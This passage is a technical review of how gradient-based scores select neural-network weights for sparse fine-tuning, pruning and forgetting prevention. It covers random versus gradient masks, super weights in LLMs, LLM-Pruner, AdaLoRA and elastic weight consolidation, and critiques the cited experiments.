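In Ploner and Akbik's experiments, the best learning rate for random masks was 7 to 70 times higher than for squared-gradient masks. They attribute this to random weights having smaller gradients. The lower curvature under random masks probably also contributes.

To check that low learning rates fail because training is too slow, Xu and Zhang kept the rate low and trained sparse random masks for longer. Accuracy on SST-2 kept rising. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* also reports that sparser masks require higher learning rates in reinforcement learning.

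The main studies differ in how well they control for this:

| Study | Masks compared | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ploner and Akbik | Random and squared-gradient | Searched separately for each |
| Mrabah and colleagues | Random and gradient | Same for both |
| Liu and colleagues | Eight scores, none random | Same for all scores |
| Xu and Zhang | Random, with no gradient mask in the main experiments | Searched for each mask size |

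Mrabah and colleagues chose a very small step size with gradient masks in mind, so each selected weight moved by only 0.00001 per step. With one image for each of EuroSAT's ten classes, the training set fits into a single batch, so 30 epochs amount to 30 steps and no weight could move by more than 0.0003 in total. With 16 images per class, there were three batches per epoch, or 90 steps. Some of the random mask's improvement from 47.0% to 74.2% may come from the extra steps rather than the extra images.

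Xu and Zhang's results suggest that this step size may be far too small for a random mask. They trained a random 0.1% of the weights in one of the same CLIP models on five other image datasets, and the best learning rate was 0.01 every time. With an Adam-type optimizer, that rate gives steps roughly a thousand times larger than those Mrabah and colleagues used. Xu and Zhang reached 98.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.5% for full fine-tuning.

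The experiments are not directly comparable, because Xu and Zhang did not limit training to a few images per class, and steps that large might cause severe overfitting on ten images. Still, mask size cannot explain the disagreement, since random and gradient masks also performed about equally at 0.1% in Ploner and Akbik's language experiments. Untuned learning rates probably account for much of the gradient masks' lead on CLIP. Measuring how much would require repeating the experiment with a separate learning-rate search for each mask.

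Even if gradient masks lost their lead over random masks, they would still be more practical. Models using them train quickly at learning rates close to those engineers already use, while a random mask may require a search across several orders of magnitude to find a good rate. This matters most when training is short or there is too little data to set some aside for the search.

### Large gradients on small weights

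The weights with the largest gradients are often small. One reason is that most weights in a trained network are close to zero, so any rule that ignores size will select mostly small weights. Another is that parts of a network with small weights can have large gradients because of their scale rather than the task, as in the earlier example of a rescaled neuron.

Some methods deliberately favour these small weights. GaLLoP trains weights that have large gradients and small pretrained values. *GEM* (2025) favours weights whose gradients are large relative to the weights' size. The usual reasons are that a step of a given length changes a small weight by a larger percentage, and that large weights may hold more of what the model learned in pretraining.

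Three scores treat the size of the weight differently. Suppose one weight is 0.01 with a gradient of 1, and another is 1 with a gradient of 2.

| | Weight 0.01, gradient 1 | Weight 1, gradient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-gradient product | 0.01 | 2 |
| Gradient magnitude | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient divided by weight | 100 | 2 |
| Relative change after a step of 0.001 | 10% | 0.1% |
| First-order fall in loss after that step | 0.001 | 0.002 |

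Dividing by the weight reverses the ranking, but changing the second weight still lowers the loss twice as much for the same step. On both the old task and the new one, the effect of a small change on the loss depends only on the gradient and the curvature, not on the weight's size. Only experiments can therefore justify dividing by the weight.

Liu and colleagues found that multiplying the gradient by the weight lowered the GLUE average on all five models, by between 0.7 and 5.5 points, so favouring large weights seems to be a mistake. They did not test a score that divides by the weight, so it is unclear from their results whether favouring small weights is any better than ignoring weight size.

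*GEM* compares its masks with random and top-gradient masks, all training 0.1% of the weights, and reports better results with its own. GEM's masks differ from top-gradient masks in two ways. They take the weights' size into account, and they vary the number of weights trained in each layer using the entropy of the layer's values, while the other two masks train the same number in every layer. The division among layers has a substantial effect on its own. On SST-2, GEM scored 89.5 with its own division and 85.3 with a uniform one on OPT-125m, and 93.8 and 92.0 on OPT-1.3b. We therefore can't tell from the overall lead over gradient masks how much comes from taking the weights' size into account.

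Xu and Zhang's random masks reached 87.3 and 93.3 on the same task with the same two models, both higher than GEM's scores with a uniform division. The training setups may differ, but a carefully tuned random mask is a strong baseline.

### Fixed and renewed masks

A method can choose its mask once or keep revising it. It can also rank all weights together or rank them separately in each layer. Liu and colleagues tried all four combinations with gradient masks, renewing the mask every 1,000 steps where it was not fixed. These are GLUE averages:

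| Model | Fixed, ranked together | Renewed, ranked together | Fixed, ranked by layer | Renewed, ranked by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 86.9 | 84.9 | 86.6 | 80.3 |
| OPT-350m | 88.5 | 86.1 | 88.7 | 81.8 |
| BERT-base | 87.4 | 88.3 | 85.0 | 83.6 |

Renewing the mask lowered the average in five of six comparisons. On CLIP, however, Mrabah and colleagues found that renewing a gradient mask at every step raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points in all 15 combinations of model and training-set size.

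The optimizer may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues had to reset Adam's running averages whenever they changed the mask, which interrupted training each time. Mrabah and colleagues used sign steps, which keep no such averages. Their runs were also short, leaving fewer opportunities for the disruption that Fu and colleagues saw when they revised masks during longer training.

Mrabah and colleagues also renewed random masks at every step, to check whether renewal helps only by letting more weights change. Average accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points overall and never by more than 0.2. The benefit of renewal on CLIP therefore seems to come from following the gradients, at least at their small step size. This experiment gives little support to the argument in *SliceFine* that resampling a random mask helps by letting training explore more directions.

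*Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* describes SpIEL, a method that makes smaller revisions to the mask by alternately dropping trainable weights with low magnitudes and adding frozen weights with large gradients. Most of the mask can then stay the same at each revision, which should reduce the disruption, but the method needs extra bookkeeping to track a changing set of weights.

Results for ranking by layer are also mixed. With fixed masks, Liu and colleagues found small differences on the OPT models and a 2.4-point advantage for ranking all weights together on BERT. Mrabah and colleagues got better averages in all 30 comparisons when they gave every weight matrix or other parameter table its own share. The gain was about 1.1 points with fixed masks and 0.3 to 0.7 points with renewed ones. Renewal probably helps correct a poor initial division, since weights in neglected layers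 can enter the mask later.

### Freezing whole groups in vision models

Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, compared gradients with other signals in a different procedure. They began by training all of the roughly 22 million weights in a vision model called DINOv2. At regular intervals, they computed a signal for each group of parameters and froze the groups where it fell below a threshold. The signal therefore had to identify groups that no longer needed training, rather than the weights with the largest gradients at the start.

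The paper's own signal uses an approximation of the Fisher information. For each parameter group, the method makes a histogram of the log Fisher values and measures how much its shape changes from one check to the next. A group counts as finished once its histogram stops changing. The paper compares this signal with five others on eight image classification tasks.

| Signal for freezing groups | Average accuracy | Average number of weights in training, in millions |
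|---|---|---|
| Change in the distribution of Fisher values | 82.7% | 7.0 |
| Size of recent updates | 77.8% | 5.6 |
| Size of Fisher values | 76.0% | 11.6 |
| Size of gradients | 70.7% | 8.1 |
| Random | 63.8% | 4.0 |
| Change in the size of Fisher values | 37.2% | 1.0 |

Selecting weights by gradient scored 6.9 points higher than selecting them at random, but it also trained twice as many weights. Rostami and colleagues adjusted the thresholds to equalize the number of weights trained, without much success. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, gradient selection reached 89.0% with 13.5 million weights trained, while random selection reached 67.2% with 3.7 million. The fairest single comparison is on a dataset of flowers, where both methods trained about 3.6 or 3.7 million weights and gradient selection reached 77.2%, compared with 70.1% for random selection.

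On photographs of pets, gradient-based selection reached only 21.7%, compared with 68.7% for random selection, a failure that is also not apparent from the averages. Rostami and colleagues note that a few layers dominate the gradient signal and that the signal declines broadly during training. A threshold based on it can therefore freeze many groups at once, even if some still need to adapt.

The poor result for random selection is compatible with the good results for random masks. A random mask over single weights leaves some weights trainable in almost every layer, but choosing groups of weights at random can freeze an entire layer, possibly including the new output layer before it has learned the task. Xu and Zhang found a milder version of this effect in language models, where training random single weights worked better than training whole columns of weight matrices.

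Across the benchmark's 19 tasks, FISH Mask averaged 57.1% while training 2% of the weights. LoRA reached 59.3% with far fewer trainable parameters, and full fine-tuning reached 60.0%. Rostami and colleagues' method had the highest average, 61.6%. They compared it with matched random selection in a separate test, on finding cracks in photographs of surfaces, and their method did better there too.

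### Random removal of fine-tuning changes

Random selection can also work after training. According to Rios and colleagues, Yu and colleagues found that they could randomly undo up to 99% of the changes that full fine-tuning made to language models' weights without significantly affecting performance. Rios and colleagues took this as a reason to train only a random subset of the weights from the start.

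The two procedures differ in which weights are trained. Yu and colleagues trained all the weights together, then undid most of the changes at random. A random mask freezes the other weights throughout training, so any solution has to come from changing the chosen weights alone. The success of random undoing shows that the changes from full fine-tuning are highly redundant, which makes the success of random masks more plausible but does not guarantee it.

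Random selection can preserve much of the effect of fine-tuning if the remaining changes are scaled up. Suppose that 10,000 small changes of similar size all push an output in the same direction. Keeping a random 1% of them leaves 100 changes and about a hundredth of the effect. Multiplying each of those changes by 100 restores the full effect. For the same reason, weights in a sparse random mask have to move further during training.

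## Single weights whose removal breaks a model

Training a randomly chosen set of weights often works because many different sets can be trained for the same task. Removing weights is riskier because a few individual weights in a language model can matter more than thousands of others combined. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of LLaMA-7B to zero and found that the model could no longer write meaningful text. They call such weights super weights.

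| Change to LLaMA-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Super weight set to zero | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| The 7,000 largest other weights set to zero | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Super weight set to zero, its activation spike restored | 721 | 50.1% |

Some of the 7,000 weights in the third row are larger than the super weight, so magnitude alone does not explain its importance.

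### Finding a super weight in one forward pass

Each block of a language model ends with a weight matrix called the down projection, which adds the block's result to a running signal that all later blocks read. Yu and colleagues found every super weight in a down projection, usually in an early layer. If x_k is an input to this matrix and w_jk connects it to output j, the output is

y_j = Σ w_jk·x_k

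On a few tokens, often just the first, one input is unusually large. When it is multiplied by a large weight, the product is far larger than the rest of the sum, which produces a spike in y_j. Skip connections, which carry the running signal past each block, keep the spike at the same size through the later layers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) had already described such spikes, and Yu and colleagues traced them to individual weights.

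A super weight can be found by running a single prompt through the model and recording the largest input and output of every down projection. The layer where both spike contains the super weight, and the positions of the input and output spikes give its column and row. In LLaMA-7B, both spikes appear in layer 2, at input 7003 and output 3968. To find any others, the weight is set to zero and the search repeated until the spikes have mostly gone. The method needs no gradients. In effect, it finds an extreme value of weight times input, the quantity behind Wanda's score. Most models had at most three super weights, and the most found in any model was six.

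Zeroing LLaMA-7B's super weight shrinks the spike by 75% and shifts probability towards common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

Yu and colleagues also restored the spike while leaving the super weight at zero, and estimated that this recovered 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because on two of the seven tests the restored model's scores match the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On the other five, the recovery averages about 31%. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from something other than the loss of the spike.

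The activation spike acts largely as a constant. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) recounts that setting massive activations to zero severely harms a model, but replacing them with their average values does little harm.

### The 2026 replication

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletion test on five models, using coordinates they attribute to Yu and colleagues. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions, mostly with four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

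| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

OLMo-7B keeps much of its accuracy because it only has to rank a few given answers, which a model can sometimes do even when it can no longer write coherent text.

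Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights they found by magnitude in each of five other models, and perplexity and accuracy hardly changed. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, perplexity stayed at 12.21 even though these weights were as large as 1.20, compared with 0.83 for the largest in OLMo-1B.

They conclude that not all language models have super weights. But they did not search these five models for activation spikes, so the experiment shows only that magnitude is a poor way to find super weights. One of the five, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a close relative of Llama-3-8B, which broke down when they zeroed three weights.

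In OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 passages of text tested, so the positions do not depend on the prompt. However, only two weights in this model were zeroed, so it is unclear how many of the nine are indispensable.

### Weights with extreme weight-gradient products

Datta and colleagues used gradients to look for critical weights. They scored each weight w by −w·g, where g is its gradient, which gives a first-order estimate of how much deleting the weight would change the loss. They computed gradients on evaluation data for each task, ranked the weights of all attention and feed-forward layers together, and set the most extreme ones to zero. They tested LLaMA-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B on two programming tests, school mathematics and common-sense questions.

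On most of these tests, zeroing the 1,500 or so weights with the largest absolute products, about one weight in two million, brought LLaMA-3.2-3B's score close to zero. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by gradient or by weight value did not cause the same collapse. Qwen3-4B answered a mathematics question by repeating the name "Greg" after the 8,000 weights with the largest absolute products were zeroed. It still solved the problem when the 8,000 weights were chosen by any of the gradient-based or weight-based methods. Datta and colleagues did not zero random weights, but the other selections show that the number of zeroed weights was not the cause.

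A gradient alone can miss weights like these because it doesn't reflect how far each weight has to move to reach zero. Suppose two weights feed the same output and so share an error signal. One is 0.0001 and receives an input of 100, while the other is 0.5 and receives an input of 20. The first has five times the gradient, but deleting it changes the output by only 0.01, while deleting the second changes it by 10. Since the largest gradients often belong to small weights, deleting the weights at the top of a gradient ranking may change almost nothing. Ranking by magnitude fails in the opposite way, by selecting large weights that receive tiny inputs.

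The size of the product −w·g seems to have identified fragile weights, but the product apparently failed as an estimate of how deleting them changes the loss. A strongly negative value predicts that deletion will lower the loss, yet deleting the weights with the lowest values also broke the models. Datta and colleagues report task scores instead of losses, but a model that can no longer complete a program is unlikely to have a lower loss. This apparent failure also weakens their explanation of the damage through the log-parameter theorem, which concerns only small relative changes.

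They did include a random control in an experiment on quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. They kept 5% or 10% of the weight groups at 16 bits and reduced the rest to 4 bits. The table gives average scores on the two programming tests.

| How they chose the groups to keep at 16 bits | LLaMA-3.2-3B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.2% | 52.3% |
| Weight magnitude | 29.7% | 52.7% |
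| SparseGPT's score | 34.8% | 52.4% |
| Average absolute weight-gradient product | 35.2% | 53.3% |

The product clearly beats random selection on LLaMA, but on Gemma it does so by only one point, which is about the standard error. It does not beat SparseGPT's score by more than the noise on either model.

Datta and colleagues' critical weights are probably not mainly super weights. They lie mostly in the last layers, while super weights are usually in early ones, and the model collapsed only after many more deletions than with super weights. The experiment therefore does not show whether a known super weight would rank near the top by weight-gradient product.

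### Whether super weights have large gradients

Nobody appears to have published the gradients of confirmed super weights. Theory gives reasons to expect both large and small ones.

For weights that feed the same output, the gradient on one token is proportional to each weight's input, so Subramanian and colleagues predict large gradients at super weights. But this argument does not apply to comparisons between weights that feed different outputs, and the error signal may be small.

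The super weight's gradient might be small partly because later layers normalize the running signal, rescaling each token's list of activations to a standard length. Suppose a token has 4,096 activations, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1. Halving the large one changes the normalized list by 6% of its length, while removing it changes the list by 137%. Extrapolating from a tiny change would predict only 6% for the removal. In LLaMA-7B, zeroing the super weight leaves a quarter of the spike. Cutting the large activation to a quarter in this example would change the normalized list by 19%, about four times what extrapolation would predict for that cut. Later layers can therefore depend heavily on the spike and still respond little to small changes in it.

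Normalization also limits the gradients that pass back through it. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, prove that this limit is inversely proportional to the typical size of the token's activations. But they also found that the first token, where the spikes usually occur, receives gradients 10 to 100 times larger than other early tokens before normalization reduces them. Skip connections also carry some of the gradient around the normalization. The limit alone therefore does not determine the size of a super weight's gradient.

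Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3, which is like varying the switch c described earlier, where the derivative of the loss at c = 1 is w·g. Amplifying LLaMA-7B's super weight raised average accuracy only from 70.1% to 70.5%, while setting it to zero halved accuracy. Accuracy is a coarse substitute for loss, but these results suggest that the loss is nearly flat around the weight's current value and changes steeply somewhere closer to zero. If so, w·g would be small and would badly underestimate the damage from removing the weight.

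McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, measured gradients on the rows of weights that write massive activations into the running signal of Pythia-410m. They used the score

−Σ w·g / Σ w²

which measures how strongly the loss pushes these weights to grow, relative to their size. It was about 0.0001, far below the weight decay coefficient of 0.01 that pulls them towards zero. Adam's rescaling of gradients resolves the apparent contradiction. After it, the push was stronger than weight decay.

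Training can therefore maintain very large activations with very small raw gradients. But the measurement covers whole rows, and McClendon and colleagues do not report whether ordinary rows have smaller raw gradients. We therefore can't infer from this measurement how a gradient score would rank a super weight.

Subramanian and colleagues came closest to measuring single weights. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they moved candidate super weights and random weights by 0.0001 and compared the changes in loss, which are roughly proportional to the gradients for such a small step. The median ratio of candidate to random was 1.09, the mean 3.39 and the maximum 72. For curvature, the median ratio was 0.86 and the mean 2.48. The typical candidate was therefore about as sensitive as a random weight, although they take these results as support for their theory. They did not show that deleting any candidate breaks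 this model, so the candidates may not be super weights.

The quantization method *SqueezeLLM* (2023), which uses squared gradients to rank sensitive weights, provides weak evidence that squared gradients can identify super weights. Yu and colleagues found that the 0.05% of weights it stores at higher precision always include the super weights. However, they describe these stored weights as outliers, so magnitude may have played a part in selecting them. In a 7-billion-parameter model, 0.05% is also about 3.5 million weights, so a weight can be included without ranking near the top.

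### Extreme weights and layer totals

In PALS, dividing sparsity among layers by summed |w·g| did worse than dividing it at random. This does not necessarily contradict Datta and colleagues' results, because they deleted only the few weights with the most extreme products, while a layer's total depends mostly on the millions of others.

In Gemma3-12B, for example, they selected at most 6,665 of the 224 million weights in a final layer. To make up half of the layer's total, these weights would need an average score about 34,000 times that of the rest. The two measures also rank layers differently. The most extreme products were mostly in the last layers, but average absolute products were highest in early and middle layers. Signed products averaged close to zero in every layer, so a signed total would be almost no help in choosing which layers to prune.

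A layer can also contain a few indispensable weights and still tolerate heavy pruning, as long as those weights are kept. Extreme scores help identify which weights to protect, but not how many of the others can be removed. The two results are therefore compatible even if the doubts about the PALS figures are unfounded.

Datta and colleagues used the products to compare layers, though to decide where to add small trainable modules rather than what to prune. They ranked all the weights in the model and gave more modules to layers with a higher average rank. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, the three versions of their score gave average accuracies of 61.9%, 61.8% and 60.3%, compared with 60.8% for the best fixed pattern. The version that came last on LLaMA came first on Gemma3-12B, with 84.4% against 83.3% for the best fixed pattern. These gains are small, and choosing the best of three versions after seeing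 the results probably exaggerates them.

They also used the products to choose which 75% of layers to update when making a model forget specific facts. On average, this worked better than updating every layer. They did not try freezing a random quarter of the layers, so some of the benefit may come from training less of the model.

### Training the critical weights alone

If super weights matter so much to a model, they might seem to be good weights to fine-tune. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on ARC-Easy by training only selected weights and freezing the rest. These are their results for OLMo-1B:

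| What they trained | Trainable parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% |
| "Super weight" positions | 100 | 25.30% |
| "Super weight" positions | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| The same 4,096 positions and their neighbours | about 36,864 | 25.59% |
| Random positions in the down projections | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| LoRA on the down projections | 1.31 million | 68.77% |
| LoRA on the attention layers | 2.1 million | 66.88% |

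Training the selected positions reduced the model's performance to chance, while training the same number of random positions improved it. OLMo-7B also fell from 73.3% to about 26% when only the selected positions were trained.

Most of the selected positions are not confirmed super weights, since Yu and colleagues list only two in OLMo-1B. The paper's descriptions of the selection method are also inconsistent. The methods section describes ranking weights by magnitude, while the limitations section describes training with the activation-spike coordinates from Yu and colleagues. Those coordinates can account for very few of the 4,096 positions, so the rest presumably came from the magnitude ranking.

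If so, the random control differs in matrix type as well as position. All the random positions were in down projections, compared with only 52% of the 100 largest weights.

A bigger problem is that Subramanian and colleagues used a single learning rate, 0.0001. With a small enough rate, the model would have barely changed and its accuracy would have stayed at about 61%. The fall to 25% therefore shows that these updates were harmful, but it doesn't show that the positions are useless for training. The selected weights changed by 8.2% on average and by up to 30.9%. Judging by Yu and colleagues' scaling test, changing one super weight by 8% would probably do little damage, so the collapse may come from changing many large weights together.

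Subramanian and colleagues offer two conflicting explanations. One is that large activations produce large gradients and ever larger updates. The other is that high curvature makes the optimizer take smaller steps at super weights, but this assumes steps of g/h (gradient divided by curvature), which Adam does not take.

Their analysis suggests why the harm from removing a weight and the benefit of updating it could differ so much. Compared with a typical weight feeding the same output, a weight whose input is M times larger has M times the gradient g and M² times the curvature h. The maximum reduction in loss from training either weight alone, g²/(2h), is therefore the same. But the Optimal Brain Damage score, ½h·w², is M² times higher for the weight with the larger input, even if the weights are equal in size. If M is 100 and the super weight is also 50 times larger than the typical weight,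 its removal score is 25 million times higher. Gradient magnitude would score it 100 times higher for training, even though the maximum reduction in loss is the same for both weights.

The gap between 64% and 26% is too large to dismiss as noise, but the random control was run only once, with one mask size on one model. Smaller differences in the table mean little. For example, LoRA on the attention layers scored 66.88% in that comparison but averaged 62.90% over ten other runs, which is below the single random result.

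Another test suggests that no small group of positions was essential for LoRA. Subramanian and colleagues found the 1,000 positions that LoRA had changed most, froze them and trained again. Over three runs each, OLMo-1B averaged 62.77% with these positions frozen and 62.72% without freezing them.

These experiments show that weights whose removal badly damages a model can be a poor choice for training at an ordinary learning rate. None of them used gradients to choose weights, so they do not test whether gradient magnitude predicts the damage from removing a weight or its suitability for training.

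### What extreme cases say about ordinary weights

One misplaced super weight can ruin a ranking that is otherwise perfect. If a score orders n weights correctly but moves the most important one to the bottom, its Spearman correlation with the correct ranking is still

1 − 6/(n + 1)

Suppose a score ranks the super weight as the least important of a model's 7 billion weights but puts all the others in the correct order. Its rank correlation with true importance is above 0.999999999, yet pruning by this score would remove the super weight first and break the model, so a high overall correlation does not make a score safe to prune with.

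A score could also fail in the opposite way, by ranking every super weight at the top and ordering all the others at random. It would pass any test that deletes its highest-scoring weights, but using it to prune half of the model would remove ordinary weights at random. Pruning depends on the bottom and middle of the ranking, which experiments like those of Yu and colleagues and Datta and colleagues do not test.

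Super weights probably do not explain why some common pruning scores work better than others. At 50% sparsity, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of about 17 after magnitude pruning and about 7 after Wanda. Zeroing the super weight alone raises perplexity to 1,211, so both methods almost certainly kept it, and the difference between them must come from ordinary weights. Pruning methods can also find the super weights with a forward pass, exempt them, and use the score to rank the billions of weights that remain.

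## Where gradient scores are used and why they persist

Many practical uses of gradient scores avoid the hardest task, ranking billions of individual weights for permanent deletion. LLM-Pruner removes whole components of a language model, AdaLoRA ranks parts of a small added module, and elastic weight consolidation makes some weights harder to change without deleting any.

### Removing whole components from a language model

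Structured pruning of a language model removes whole rows and columns of its weight matrices. *LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) first identifies which rows and columns must be removed together. When a neuron is removed, any neuron whose only input comes from it or whose only output goes to it must also be removed. Repeating this until no more neurons are added produces a group, such as one attention head with its share of four weight matrices. With 20% of LLaMA-7B removed, perplexity was 19 with grouping and 68,378 when each matrix lost its own lowest-scoring parts.

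Ma and colleagues then score each group using gradients from ten passages of 128 tokens. The scores they tried were the absolute value of the sum of w·g within each matrix, the sum of |w·g| over individual weights, and the sum of squared products over passages. They remove the lowest-scoring groups, then repair some of the damage with about three hours of LoRA training on 50,000 examples. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on common-sense tests before that training. Vicuna is a version of LLaMA trained for conversation, and ChatGLM is a separate bilingual model.

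| Score | LLaMA-7B, 20% removed | Vicuna-7B, 20% removed | ChatGLM-6B, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 63.3 | 62.8 | 47.1 |
| Magnitude | 42.7 | 40.4 | 42.4 |
| Random | 52.7 | 52.2 | 45.2 |
| Absolute value of summed products | 53.3 | 52.8 | 46.2 |
| Sum of absolute products | 56.7 | 56.3 | 36.5 |
| Sum of squared products | 56.8 | 56.8 | – |

The sum of absolute products beats random selection by 4 points on the two related models and trails it by almost 9 on the third. The reason is unclear, but the result shows why a score should be retested before it is used on a different model.

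On LLaMA-13B, the lead over random selection fell only slightly with the short retraining, from 4.7 points to 4.2 (64.0% against 59.8%; the unpruned model scored 65.0%). The result for magnitude selection changed much more, from 6 points below random to 2 points above it.

Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Adaptive Large Language Models Structured Pruning via Hybrid-grained Weight Importance Assessment*, used gradient scores to remove half of LLaMA-7B. Scoring single weights kept more of the early layers, while scoring whole groups of weights kept more of the late ones. Group size may not fully explain this difference, because the two scores also average gradients differently. One accumulates them passage by passage, and the other processes several passages at once. Mixing the two scores gave 2.8 points more accuracy than LLM-Pruner at this sparsity.

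### Dividing an adapter's budget

LoRA adds two small matrices to each weight matrix. Their shared width, called the rank, is normally the same throughout the model, but *AdaLoRA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lets it vary. AdaLoRA represents each addition as P·Λ·Q, where Λ is a list of strengths that each multiply one column of P and one row of Q. Setting a strength to zero switches off that column and row without erasing them, so later training can bring them back.

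AdaLoRA starts with about 1.5 times as many of these triplets as it finally keeps. After a warm-up period, it repeatedly scores all the triplets across the model and switches off the lowest-scoring ones. A triplet's score is the score of its strength plus the average score of the numbers in its column and the average score of those in its row. Each number's score is |w·g|, smoothed over recent batches and multiplied by a measure of how much |w·g| varies. In the largest setting for the language model DeBERTaV3-base, 576 triplets remain, an average of eight per matrix.

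Zhang, Chen and colleagues searched for the best learning rate separately for each method. With about 1.3 million trainable parameters, AdaLoRA averaged 89.3 on GLUE, compared with 88.3 for LoRA and 88.1 for full fine-tuning. Their tests of the components suggest that gradients deserve only part of the credit:

| Method | SST-2 | RTE | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 94.95 | 85.20 | 69.82 |
| AdaLoRA, scored by strength alone | 95.87 | 88.00 | 70.38 |
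| AdaLoRA, scored by \|w·g\| | 95.64 | 88.10 | 70.19 |
| AdaLoRA, full score | 96.10 | 88.09 | 71.45 |

Ranking by strength alone requires no gradient, but it does as well as |w·g| and accounts for about three quarters of the average gain over LoRA. On SST-2, writing the addition as P·Λ·Q produces half of the gain even when every matrix keeps the same rank. These comparisons also don't include a random division of the budget, so they do not isolate the value of the ranking.

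### Protecting old skills

A network that learns a new task usually loses its skill at earlier ones. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation to reduce this loss. After training on the old task, they record each weight's value w* and its Fisher score F on the old data. Training on the new task then minimizes

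L_new + ½λ·Σ F·(w − w*)²

where the sum runs over all the weights and λ sets how strongly to protect the old task. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards w*, with a stiffness proportional to F.

Suppose a weight's best value is 0 for the old task and 1 for the new one, the new loss has a curvature of 1, and λ is 1. After training, the weight settles at 1/(1 + F), which is 0.1 when F = 9 and 0.99 when F = 0.01.

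The stiffness comes from approximating the old task's loss as a quadratic around w*, the weights learned on that task. Near a minimum, the Fisher information F approximates the loss's curvature, can be computed from first derivatives alone and is never negative. The penalty therefore estimates how much the old loss rises as the weights move. Unlike deletion, the method keeps weights fairly close to w*, where this estimate is most reliable.

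Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained networks on a series of digit-reading tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. With ordinary training, the networks forgot earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally left too little freedom to learn new ones. Elastic weight consolidation let the networks learn new tasks while retaining earlier ones. On sets of ten Atari games, it let one network learn several games, though with lower scores than ten separate networks would achieve. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

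Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the score by adding noise to the weights of a game-playing network. Noise concentrated on low-scoring weights did less harm than noise spread evenly, which supports the ranking. But noise added only in directions where the score predicted no effect did as much harm as the noise concentrated on low-scoring weights. They concluded that the score underestimates the importance of some weights.

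### Freezing and training with the same score

Elastic weight consolidation keeps weights with high squared gradients nearly fixed, while FISH Mask trains only those weights. Both choices can be reasonable because the methods compute the score on different data and at different times.

A small change to a high-scoring weight changes the model's predictions a lot. Most such changes do harm on the old task, because the model has finished training on it and predicts well. The same sensitivity is useful on a new task, where the model has not yet been trained and predicts poorly. Before training, part of the score usually also comes from a nonzero mean gradient, which means that adjusting the weight can lower the loss.

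By this reasoning, the weights to train are those that score high on the new task and low on the old one. Ploner and Akbik chose weights this way with a mask that divided one score by the other, but its lead over random weights was not statistically significant. When the same weights score high on both tasks, the two goals conflict. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that similar tasks shared high-scoring weights throughout the network, while very different ones shared them mainly near the output.

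### Is it the cost?

A common explanation for why gradient scores persist is that they take little computation. In a typical layer, the forward pass does one matrix multiplication and the backward pass does two of the same size, one for the gradients of the inputs and one for those of the weights. Gradient scoring therefore takes about three times the arithmetic of a forward pass, no matter how many weights are scored. Measuring importance directly takes a separate forward pass for each weight or group.

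Memory is a bigger burden. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Their gradients take up another 14, and backpropagation must also store activations. Wanda needs only one number per input and can process one layer at a time. A full Hessian is far too large to store, and even the curvature scores that Molchanov and colleagues tried took 30 times as long to compute as gradients.

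Published times show that the way of averaging matters as much as the choice of score. van de Ven timed several versions of elastic weight consolidation on CIFAR-10, where training without protection took 627 seconds:

| Score | Accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Squared gradients of batches of 128 | 83.4% | 40 s |
| Squared gradients of single examples | 83.3% | 190 s |
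| Exact Fisher, 500 examples | 84.6% | 41 s |
| Exact Fisher, all examples | 84.9% | 345 s |

Most of the extra time comes from handling examples one at a time. Computing the exact score on 500 examples took no longer than the batched shortcut and gave an accuracy 1.2 points higher, though each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

Li and colleagues found that computing the scores took 698 seconds for FISH Mask and more than 14 hours for a method that compares 22 tasks. Reusing Adam's running average took less than a second, but it requires the optimizer's saved state, which developers seldom release with a model. Li and colleagues also suspect that some methods are used less because they need data and gradients. For example, a popular library for merging models leaves out the merging method that uses Fisher scores.

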